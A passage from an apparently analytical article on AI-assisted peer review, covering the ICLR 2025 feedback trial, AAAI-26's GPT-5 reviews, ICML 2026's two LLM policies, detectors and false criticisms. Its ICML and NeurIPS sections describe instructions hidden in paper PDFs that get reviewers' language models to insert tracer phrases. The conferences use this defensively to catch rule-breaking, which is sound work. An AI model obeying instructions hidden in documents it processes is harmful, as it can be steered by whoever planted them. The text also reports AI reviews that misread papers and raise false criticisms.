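None of the four tests checks whether the feedback is true. The critic was instructed to check every quotation and factual claim against the paper, and the actors could tell a reviewer that the paper already answered a question only if they were certain and could quote the passage. This caution probably prevented some false corrections, but it also meant that the system rarely commented on misunderstandings, which can harm an author more than vagueness can. Nearly half of its suggestions asked reviewers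 to be more specific about a concern with the paper's methods.

#### How many reviewers revised their reviews

Before reviewing began, ICLR randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The system suggested no changes to 2,692 reviews in the feedback group, and its feedback on another 829 failed its own tests, so 18,946 reviews received feedback. The preprint's headline figure of more than 20,000 is the number of reviews chosen for feedback.

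Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of feedback, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that the system classed as already good, while the control group includes such reviews. If reviewers in the feedback group who received no feedback revised as often as the control group, the revision rate for the whole feedback group was about 24%. The effect would then be 14 or 15 percentage points instead of 17, which is still large for an optional message.

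Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise. Most reviews arrived two or three days before the deadline, so lack of time may partly explain the low uptake.

Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions. That is two-thirds of the suggestions received by reviewers who revised, but fewer than one in five of the 69,836 that the system sent. A language model made this count by comparing reviews before and after revision. On a test set of 222 suggestions, its labels matched a person's 92% of the time.

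Some of the changes were clear improvements. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. After the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification did not cover other visual tasks. The system offered two example questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

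In the second case, a model wrote the part that made the review more specific. Zou had told reviewers beforehand, in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, that the system would not write reviews, and its designers did not intend it to supply new ideas. The authors who received those two questions could not tell where the questions came from, because only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback.

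#### What "better" meant

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 only from reviews where the reviewer had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the result describes what happens when reviewers follow most of the advice. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, ICLR's own summary by Zou and Thakkar, says that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases. That is too broad, since nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback did not change at all.

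Length may also have influenced the two judges. Reviewers who revised after getting feedback added 80 words on average. Kim and colleagues note that in the NeurIPS 2022 study by Goldberg and colleagues, evaluators rated reviews more highly when researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information.

The other results come from comparing everyone in the feedback group, including people who ignored the advice, with the control group. These results are more reliable evidence of cause and effect, and the differences are small.

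| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review before authors saw it | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of greater engagement, but authors could equally have written more because they had more requests to answer. That would be an improvement only if the requests were worth making.

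Acceptance rates showed no statistically significant difference between the roughly 7,700 papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and the 3,850 with none. With groups of that size, the true effect could range from a slight decrease to an increase of about 3 percentage points. The feedback also didn't change average scores.

#### What the reviewers thought of it

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. The reviewers rated the feedback 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for constructiveness on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral. In the interviews, several called it generic, and some had read it but ignored it. Those who revised mostly added explanations or clarified their wording. One said the language had changed but the decisions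 had not.

Many of the reviewers felt the system was helping with the wrong part of the job. They wanted help finding related work or understanding an unfamiliar area, and they didn't think polishing sentences was the hard part of reviewing. Some also thought the extra detail was unnecessary unless authors asked for it. Chen and colleagues therefore question whether ICLR should treat a longer review as a better one.

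The survey probably overstates how favourably reviewers responded, because 57% of the participants said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The survey doesn't show whether they were overconfident or had written reviews that needed less work.

### AAAI-26: a labelled AI review beside the human ones

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review got one AI review and at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI review system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.

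The software first converted each PDF into text that preserved the equations and tables, because the model had misread some of them in early tests. GPT-5 then went through the paper five times:

- **Story:** whether the paper identifies a real gap in earlier work and supports its main claim.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher could follow it easily.
- **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate.
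- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and figures are right.
- **Significance:** how the work compares with related published research.

The model could run code during the evaluations and correctness passes and search the web during the significance pass. Each pass built on the results of the earlier ones. The model then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Producing all 22,977 reviews took less than 24 hours and cost under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

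Each AI review listed strengths, weaknesses and references but gave no score or recommendation, so nobody could average it with the human scores or count it as another vote. A long list of weaknesses can still make a paper look worse.

#### Where people inspected the AI reviews

When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that human experts would review all model-generated content. The organisers first ran 30% of the papers through the five passes and inspected the output before continuing. Once all the reviews were complete, a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checked them for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities. People then read every review it flagged.

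That check could not catch a false criticism, because o4-mini did not have the paper. The organisers tested the references separately, using software and manual checks on 100 randomly chosen reviews. They found only one error among 1,356 citations, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. Invented references, a common fault of language models, were evidently rare.

The conference committee was therefore mostly responsible for finding technical mistakes in the AI reviews. Under AAAI's instructions to reviewers, the senior programme committee members, who recommend which papers go forward, and the area chairs above them could read an AI review as soon as it was ready. Ordinary reviewers saw it only after submitting their own reviews, so it could not influence their first judgement.

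This order protected the reviewers' independence, but it kept authors from correcting mistakes in the AI review, such as a misread proof, during the first of the two phases. Senior members used the two human reviews and the AI review to decide which papers to reject in that phase, and a rejected paper's authors and reviewers saw the AI review only when the decision came out. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that authors may rebut the AI review just as they would a human one, but only authors whose papers reached the second phase got that chance. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase also could not correct mistakes in the human reviews before the decision.

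AAAI also addresses responsibility for wrong or harmful AI reviews in its FAQ. It says that people make all the decisions and that senior members must exclude harmful content, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether the technical criticisms are correct. Reviewers could report a faulty AI review to the chairs, who could regenerate or remove it, but in the first phase they could do so only when it was too late to affect the decision.

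#### The survey

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single AI or human review. They rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria that applied to both. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the reader had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

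The size of these differences is doubtful because different mixes of authors and committee members rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors gave every review a 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review a 1, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The AI reviews would then average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, an apparent AI advantage of 0.36 points even though neither group preferred AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found a stronger preference for AI among authors. The mix therefore probably doesn't explain the whole preference, but the combined figures are a poor guide to its strength.

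On questions about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents overall found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

It is hard to know whether 13.8% is too low or too high. Committee members may have been right to ignore minor criticisms, or they may have been reluctant to reconsider their opinions. Nobody recorded whether those who changed their minds were responding to a valid point or a false one.

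Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to respond, which could have skewed the results. Only 575 of the author responses were about AI reviews, so they covered at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong feelings about AI were presumably more likely to answer, and 57.8% of respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful. The large sample makes the results unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't correct for self-selection.

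#### The SPECS test with planted errors

To test more directly what the system could catch, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five passes. They had a newer model, GPT-5.4, plant errors in the source files of 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered papers with one error each. They reviewed each altered paper with the full AAAI system and also with a single prompt asking for a review. A model then judged whether each review had identified the planted error. Two people checked 40 of these judgements and agreed that 39 were correct.

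| Type of planted error | Papers | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The longer process clearly helped, but the system still missed 283 of the 783 errors, or more than a third.

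Some of those misses may not matter. Two people independently examined 35 of the planted errors and agreed that only 22 were worth raising in a peer review. They considered nine too minor and disagreed about four. A good reviewer might notice some of the minor errors and leave them out, so the overall score partly measures how willing a reviewer is to raise minor points.

The correctness result is more informative because both people considered six of the seven sampled errors of this type worth raising. The system missed 34 of 144 correctness errors, almost a quarter. A committee member who knows that the AI checked the equations may assume they are right if it reported no errors, but it missed too many for that assumption to be safe.

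SPECS did not count false criticisms, so a system could improve its score by making more criticisms. It also did not have human reviewers read the altered papers. The earlier experiment, in which one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, does not show that the AI is far better than human reviewers, because the errors were different and the people were working under ordinary time pressure.

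#### Weak judgement of novelty and significance

The most frequent complaint in the 320 usable written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. One author wrote that it could miss the novelty of work that departs slightly from mainstream approaches. Others complained about long reviews that gave too much space to minor issues.

SPECS offers some support for the main complaint, since the system caught fewer errors of significance than of any other type. The significance pass identified 82 of the 154 planted errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were lost when the system put the reviews together. This evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because the two human checkers agreed on only three of the seven significance errors they examined.

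The design may also have made novelty harder to judge. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, almost a year before it reviewed these papers, so it depended on web search for later work. It was instructed to disregard preprints and other work that had not passed peer review. This kept unreliable sources out of the reviews, but AI researchers often post results as preprints months before a conference publishes them, so the model could call an idea new when specialists had been discussing it for half a year.

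AAAI's FAQ says that subjective judgements remain with human reviewers, and Biswas and colleagues describe human and AI strengths as complementary. That division of labour seems sensible, but it would improve reviews only if people used the AI's technical checks to free up time to judge importance. The trial did not measure how they spent their time, and some respondents said the long AI reviews gave them more to read.

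### What each arrangement asks of people

ICLR reviewers had to decide whether a suggestion improved their own comment. A reviewer who has read the paper and knows what the comment was meant to say is well placed to judge this, and can ignore a bad suggestion without making the review worse. At AAAI, senior committee members had to decide whether a criticism of someone else's paper was true. Checking an alleged gap in a proof requires reading the proof, and a person overseeing many papers may not have time.

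The AAAI arrangement is easier to audit than ICLR's because the AI review is labelled and the authors and reviewers eventually see all of it. At ICLR, a suggestion that a reviewer adopted became an unmarked part of the human review. The AI feedback could also have led a reviewer to drop a valid question by wrongly stating that the paper answered it, and the authors and the area chair would never have known about the question. The strict rule about quoting the paper should have made this rare, but the trial did not report how often it happened.

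AI feedback can also influence authors when no acceptance decision is involved. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a randomised experiment with 31,020 manuscripts that researchers had posted online. Sending authors AI feedback raised the share who revised their manuscript within a month by about 13% in relative terms.

### Why neither trial shows whether decisions improved

ICLR could compare acceptance rates because it had randomised the papers, but the rate doesn't show which papers were accepted. If the feedback had led the conference to accept 100 strong papers in place of 100 weak ones, or the reverse, the rate would have been the same. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to judge the papers independently of the reviews, and experts often disagree about which papers deserve acceptance.

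AAAI had no comparison group, because every paper in full review received an AI review. Its trial therefore can't show whether the AI reviews changed the acceptance rate or improved the choice of papers. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, and SPECS measured error detection on papers that no committee was considering. In both trials, the people who ran the system also evaluated it.

NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, a newer trial, has a stronger design for comparing reviews. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI help, open-ended use of a model, or more structured guidance in using one. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. This design avoids the uneven mix of raters in AAAI's survey. Like the randomised experiment at ICML 2026, however, it measures the quality of reviews, not of decisions.

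AAAI is continuing its pilot at the 2027 conference with a revised system. The AI reviews again give no scores, and reviewers still see them only after submitting their own. The published procedure adds an AI review to the human reviews in the first phase and doesn't mention leaving any group of papers without one, so this trial will probably also lack a comparison group.

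## Do reviewers follow rules that reserve judgement for people?

At ICLR 2025 and AAAI-26, the organisers chose the model, wrote its instructions and kept its output. Most AI use in peer review is harder to see, because a reviewer pastes a draft or a whole manuscript into a chatbot and the conference receives only the finished review. Conferences and journals therefore depend on rules, most of which reserve judgement of the paper for the reviewer.

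### What the rules allow

In May 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
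| The venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Conferences that allow some AI use mostly allow help with language. The journals emphasize confidentiality more, since a chatbot's provider may store an unpublished manuscript or train on it. Of the 18 journals that allow some AI use, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript.

Large publishers tend to be strict too. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, which found that most prohibit reviewers from using AI to write or help write reports. Research funders have similar rules for grant applications. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and the National Science Foundation barred reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved.

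Conferences differ on which tasks a model may do. According to Kim and colleagues, the computer vision conference CVPR banned AI in 2026, while CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, let reviewers get help with wording but not share the paper with a model. NeurIPS 2025 also let reviewers ask a model to explain concepts. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model.

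Even specialists read these rules differently. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists ICLR 2026 among the venues that allow AI only for polishing a review's language, while Kim and colleagues list it among those that forbid no particular use but require disclosure. A reviewer who skims the instructions could easily get them wrong.

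### How common AI use is, and how well software detects it

About half of reviewers say they use AI. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% said so. In a survey after ICML 2026, 50.5% of 1,311 reviewers said they had used a language model while reviewing for that conference.

Shen and Wang (2026) estimated the growth of AI-generated reviews in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*. They trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and imitations written by a DeepSeek model. It labelled almost no ICLR reviews from 2022 or 2023 as AI-generated, but 7% of those from 2024 and 20% of those from 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from 2% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. The near-zero results for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the classifier rarely mistakes unaided writing for a model's. The later figures are rougher,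 because the classifier was trained on only one model's writing and had to label every review as either human or AI.

AI probably helped with more than half of the reviews for ICLR 2026, but detectors give different estimates of how many it wrote entirely and how many it only refined. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared a new detector with one from the company Pangram Labs on the reviews of about 600 papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined with AI. The new detector classed 5% as fully AI-generated and 61% as refined with AI. Pangram was also the source of the widely reported claim that AI had written 21% of that year's ICLR reviews.

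Saha and colleagues tested detectors on reviews whose origin they knew. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped write them, and had models polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. The table shows how often two commercial detectors labelled a review "AI" in the harder of the study's two tests, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

| How the review was made | Pangram | GPTZero |
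|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it without AI | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The results for expanded notes cast doubt on the 21% figure. A reviewer who reads a paper, lists six criticisms and has a model write them up breaks the rules of many venues but has still judged the paper. Pangram would nearly always label that review "AI", just as it would a review that a model wrote for someone who had not read the paper.

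The results for polished reviews show the risk of false accusations. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations. That number would be right only if people had written every review and polished it with AI. If they had done so for a third of the reviews, there would be about 750 wrongful accusations, which is still far too many when someone can lose a paper over an accusation.

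Pangram is more likely to flag some reviewers than others. It flagged 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished but 5.5% of those that a Qwen model had polished. It also flagged at least 1% of human reviews that software had translated out of English and back, so reviewers who draft in another language may be more likely to be flagged.

### ICML's two policies

ICML banned language models in reviewing in 2025. In November of that year, its programme chairs surveyed past reviewers about the next conference and found them divided. They describe the result in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Instead of one rule, ICML 2026 had two:

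- **Conservative policy:** reviewers may not use a language model at any stage. Ordinary spelling and grammar checkers and web search are still allowed.
- **Permissive policy:** reviewers may use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They may not ask it to assess the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or draft any of the review.

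Reviewers under the permissive policy could upload papers only to what ICML called privacy-compliant services, which do not train on users' data and limit how long they keep it. The chairs admitted they could not realistically enforce this. They also knew that allowing reviewers to polish their writing with AI would rule out some detection tools. But about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use AI this way, and about 40% said a ban on AI writing help would hamper them.

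Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper if they were willing to follow it when reviewing. Authors required it for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked in advance, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and 49.9% would accept either. Support for a ban was much lower than in the chairs' survey, where about 40% of 74 past reviewers had strongly preferred one. ICML still placed 63% of its reviewers under the ban, and most of them had said they would accept either policy.

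ICML required every reviewer to confirm on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy. The form also stated that ICML could reject the submissions of reviewers who broke it.

### What the randomised experiment found

Kim and colleagues used the two policies to run one experiment with papers and another with reviewers. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, randomly moved 1,686 to the ban, and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

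The reviewer experiment included only people who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues randomly placed 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. They compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers with at least one review from each group.

| | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Same paper: permissive reviewers minus banned reviewers |
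|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chair's quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Scores, confidence and decisions hardly differed between the policies. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy in the paper experiment and about 5.5% longer in the reviewer experiment. Given the number of papers, the true difference in acceptance rates could still be about two percentage points in either direction.

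Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy in the paper experiment, but not in the reviewer experiment. Adjusting for review length halved the difference from 0.08 to 0.04, so length may explain part of it. The difference probably also reflects who wrote the reviews, because reviewers who preferred the permissive policy never reviewed papers under the ban. The reviewer experiment avoids this problem, so it is the better guide to the rule's effect.

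#### Why this doesn't measure the effect of AI use

Kim and colleagues assigned policies, but reviewers decided for themselves whether to use a model. Some used one despite the ban, and some under the permissive policy chose not to. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of changing a conference's rule, which may be much smaller than the effect of a reviewer starting to use AI.

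How much the experiment can show about the effect of model use on scores depends on how far the rule changed behaviour. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers through Pangram, which classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a gap of about 13 percentage points. If using a model raised a reviewer's score by half a point, and the policy changed behaviour in only 13 of every 100 reviews, the average score would rise by 0.065 (0.5 × 0.13). The experiment's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so it can't rule out a half-point effect.

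The gap in reported use was much wider in the later survey, where 22.5% reported using AI under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy. If those figures are right, the same interval rules out any effect larger than about 0.1 points. Any conclusion about AI use from the experiment therefore depends on how many people followed the rules, which is hard to measure.

An average effect would also combine very different uses. Asking a model to fix a sentence is unlikely to change a score, while asking it for a list of weaknesses might.

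### How many reviewers broke the rules

ICML hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers, telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. ICML drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instructions and mentioned them. The chairs estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban.

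The table compares these matches with the survey and the Pangram results.

| Evidence of AI use | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the hidden phrases | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported any use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who reported a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews Pangram classed as AI-written or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The 1.5% is a minimum because the hidden phrases catch only reviewers who give the model the PDF and submit its text with the phrases intact. They miss anyone who asks a model to polish their own draft without attaching the paper. In ICML's own tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, and reviewers could read about the method online for almost the whole review period.

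The survey counts reviewers instead of reviews, so someone who used a model for one paper out of five counts as a user. It probably understates rule-breaking, because Kim and colleagues did not invite reviewers whom ICML had already caught. Only about 7% of all reviewers answered. Holders of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented, although correcting for this barely changed the results. No such correction can account for reviewers who broke the rules and either ignored the survey or denied breaking them.

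Pangram's figure could be too high or too low. In the test by Saha and colleagues, it classed 75% of AI-polished reviews as human-written, so it misses much light AI use. It also classed 11 of 100 human reviews as mixed after the researchers accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly, and ICML's ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers. But 11% is too few to explain why half the reviews under the ban did not look human-written. Since Pangram labelled none of the unaided reviews as AI or mixed, the true rate of AI use under the ban was probably well above 22.5%.

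#### Which rules they broke

The survey's violation rates, 22.5% under the ban and 36.5% under the permissive policy, count different offences, so they don't show that reviewers obeyed the ban better. Using a model to polish one sentence broke the ban, but reviewers broke the permissive policy only if they gave the model part of the assessment. Under that policy, 24.2% of reviewers used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. The 36.5% is therefore more direct evidence that reviewers hand over judgement that the rules reserve for them.

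Some uses were hard to classify. Under the permissive policy, 40.7% of reviewers had a model check the paper's technical correctness, which the rules did not explicitly mention. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were allowed. One said a model may sometimes have influenced them to change their final judgement.

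The ban still seems to have kept many people from using AI. Under the ban, 77.5% of reviewers reported not using AI, compared with 8.5% under the permissive policy. Of the non-users who explained their choice, 61.7% mentioned the rules.

#### The 497 rejected papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), by ICML's chairs, reports that the hidden phrases exposed LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people under the ban. ICML deleted the reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to the 398 people, out of the 506, who were reviewing in return for submitting their own work.

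The evidence against these reviewers was strong, but the penalty also affected co-authors who may not have known about the breach. Area chairs had to look for replacement reviewers, and the chairs warned that some of the people they had punished might stop responding about other papers.

ICML took no action over matches under the permissive policy. A reviewer under that policy could have uploaded the paper legitimately, asked the model to polish a draft review, and received the phrases along with the corrections.

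In 2026, NeurIPS hid instructions in papers to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the instructions after converting a paper to a Word document. Auer first recommended rejecting the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers, but withdrew the objection after finding the same instructions in another paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the instructions that they should not penalise the paper, but reviewers get this advice only if they ask.

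One of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. A match on such a phrase is much weaker evidence than a match on a random pair from ICML's list, unless NeurIPS requires several matches or other proof.

### Do reviewers check what the model gives them?

Most reviewers say they follow these rules. Of 656 ICML reviewers who had used a model, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully", and 82.6% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. About one in six, however, would hesitate over at least some claims, even though both policies made them responsible for the whole review.

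Nobody observed the checking, and people have a reason to call their own work careful, especially after admitting to AI use. They may also be honestly mistaken about how careful they were. In the experiments on over-reliance, people missed many of the errors in suggestions they were supposed to check.

Other answers in the survey should make us cautious about this one. Among reviewers who used a model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. Yet in the reviewer experiment, area chairs rated the reviews no higher under the permissive policy, and reviewers reported no more confidence in their scores. The experiment compared policies rather than users and non-users, so it doesn't directly contradict the survey. But benefits as common as the survey suggests ought to have produced some difference between the policies.

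### Area chairs use models to merge reviews

ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on language models. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 (46.9%) had used one. Among the 72 who described what they did, 47.2% had used the model to polish their writing and 45.8% to combine the views of different reviewers. A few had used it to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses (8.3%) or to draft parts of the meta-review (5.6%), which is the area chair's written summary and recommendation.

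About one in five of the area chairs who answered had used a model to merge reviews. Merging reviews is closer to the final decision than polishing one review, because the area chair has to decide whether a lone objection outweighs several favourable opinions. A summary that treats the objection as a minority view could settle that question before the area chair has thought about it. The survey asked reviewers, but not area chairs, how carefully they had verified a model's output.

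Using an outside chatbot to merge reviews also means sharing confidential text. NeurIPS, for example, requires both area chairs and reviewers to keep everything about the review process confidential. Some area chairs at ICML avoided AI because they didn't know whether the conference allowed it, so clear rules for area chairs would be an easy improvement.

### Which kind of rule would work?

Supporters of a complete ban argue that authors are entitled to a judgement from their peers. Of the ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 11.8% said that peer review should be left to people however capable the models become. Some respondents also feared that any permitted use would gradually expand. A ban is also simpler to enforce, because any sign of AI is a breach. Saha and colleagues ran AI-written reviews through software that disguises a model's style, and the AI detector Pangram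 still classed 92.8% of them as AI or mixed.

They also point out that a ban mostly catches careless people and encourages others to hide their use better. At ICML, at least a fifth of the reviewers who answered the survey broke the ban, though all of them had either asked for it or agreed to accept it. A ban would presumably be less effective among people who had not agreed to it.

A rule that allows AI for listed tasks is closer to what most reviewers want. In each group that Kim and colleagues surveyed, at least 93% supported some AI use, usually for polishing text or understanding the paper, but far fewer wanted models to judge originality or significance. However, reviewers can use a chatbot for all these tasks in one conversation, and can even break the rule by accident. When Saha and colleagues asked models to polish reviews without telling them to preserve the content, the models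 sometimes added criticisms that the reviewer had not made.

A conference could instead provide its own tool and record how people use it. NeurIPS is doing this in its 2026 experiment, which logs everything participating reviewers type and the model's answers, with random codes in place of names. Such logs could show whether people form a view before consulting the model and whether they question its answers, which would be far better evidence than a survey. But the participants are volunteers who know they are being recorded, so they may behave better than most reviewers. A permanent official tool could protect confidential papers and give everyone equal access, though reviewers could still use another chatbot.

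The remaining option is to hold reviewers responsible for what they submit, however they produced it. ICLR came close to this in 2026. Its reviewers had to disclose AI use and answer for the model's output, and it planned penalties for false or misleading claims whether or not a model was involved. Under this approach, an invented reference is a breach whether a person or a model wrote it, so nobody has to guess which. Some ICML respondents preferred this approach because they thought unenforceable rules only punish honest reviewers.

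Making reviewers responsible for their reviews does little, however, unless someone notices the bad ones. An area chair can quickly look up a reference but, as with AAAI's AI reviews, may not have time to check an objection to a proof. A reviewer could also submit an accurate AI-written review without having formed any opinion of the paper. Accountability alone would not prevent that, although most of the other rules are meant to protect independent judgement.

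If a conference lets reviewers polish their text with AI, a detector's score is too weak to justify punishing anyone. Conferences can still use detectors to decide which reviews a person should examine, as ICLR did in 2026. Penalties should rest on stronger evidence, such as a match with ICML's random phrases or a reference that does not exist.

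## Which errors can AI-assisted peer review add or let through?

AI can add an error to a review, such as a false claim that the paper lacks an experiment. It can also miss an error in the paper, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. Authors can dispute a false criticism if the conference lets them reply before it decides, but an error that no reviewer mentions usually stays in the paper.

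### False claims in reviews

A model can misread a paper by, for example, reversing the trend in a figure, dropping a term from a formula, or criticizing the paper for omitting something that is in the appendix. These examples come from *TADDLE* (2026), which describes a system for spotting poor AI-written reviews.

After the AAAI-26 pilot, respondents complained that AI reviews had misread equations and tables. In the tests for *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), models received only the text of each paper, yet some of their reviews commented on specific figures. Such comments were rare, but an author cannot tell that the model was never given the figure.

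Invented references were rare in AAAI's AI reviews, although that system could search the web and a reviewer's own chatbot might do worse.

Human reviewers also make false claims, perhaps more often than AI reviewers. *Sem-Detect* used a language model to look for false claims in reviews and found an average of 0.32 per human review and between 0.03 and 0.17 per AI review, depending on which model wrote the review. However, a language model may accept a misreading that it would have made itself, so these figures could understate the false claims in AI reviews. *HalluPeer* (2026) also reports false claims in real reviews, but says it remains hard to tell whether a person or a model made them.

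AI reviews can contain many false criticisms even with a low error rate, because they raise so many points. When Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, its reviews raised a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. If one concern in ten were wrong, authors would have to answer three or four false criticisms from GPT-5 and about one from a person.

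Researchers rarely count these false criticisms. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments presumably identified real weaknesses in the original papers, but nobody checked. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 35% for tools that look for errors in papers. They also describe a trial at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, in which authors rate the accuracy of AI reviews that play no part in decisions. Authors can easily tell when a model has misread their table, though they are not neutral judges of criticism.

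### Fabricated references in accepted papers

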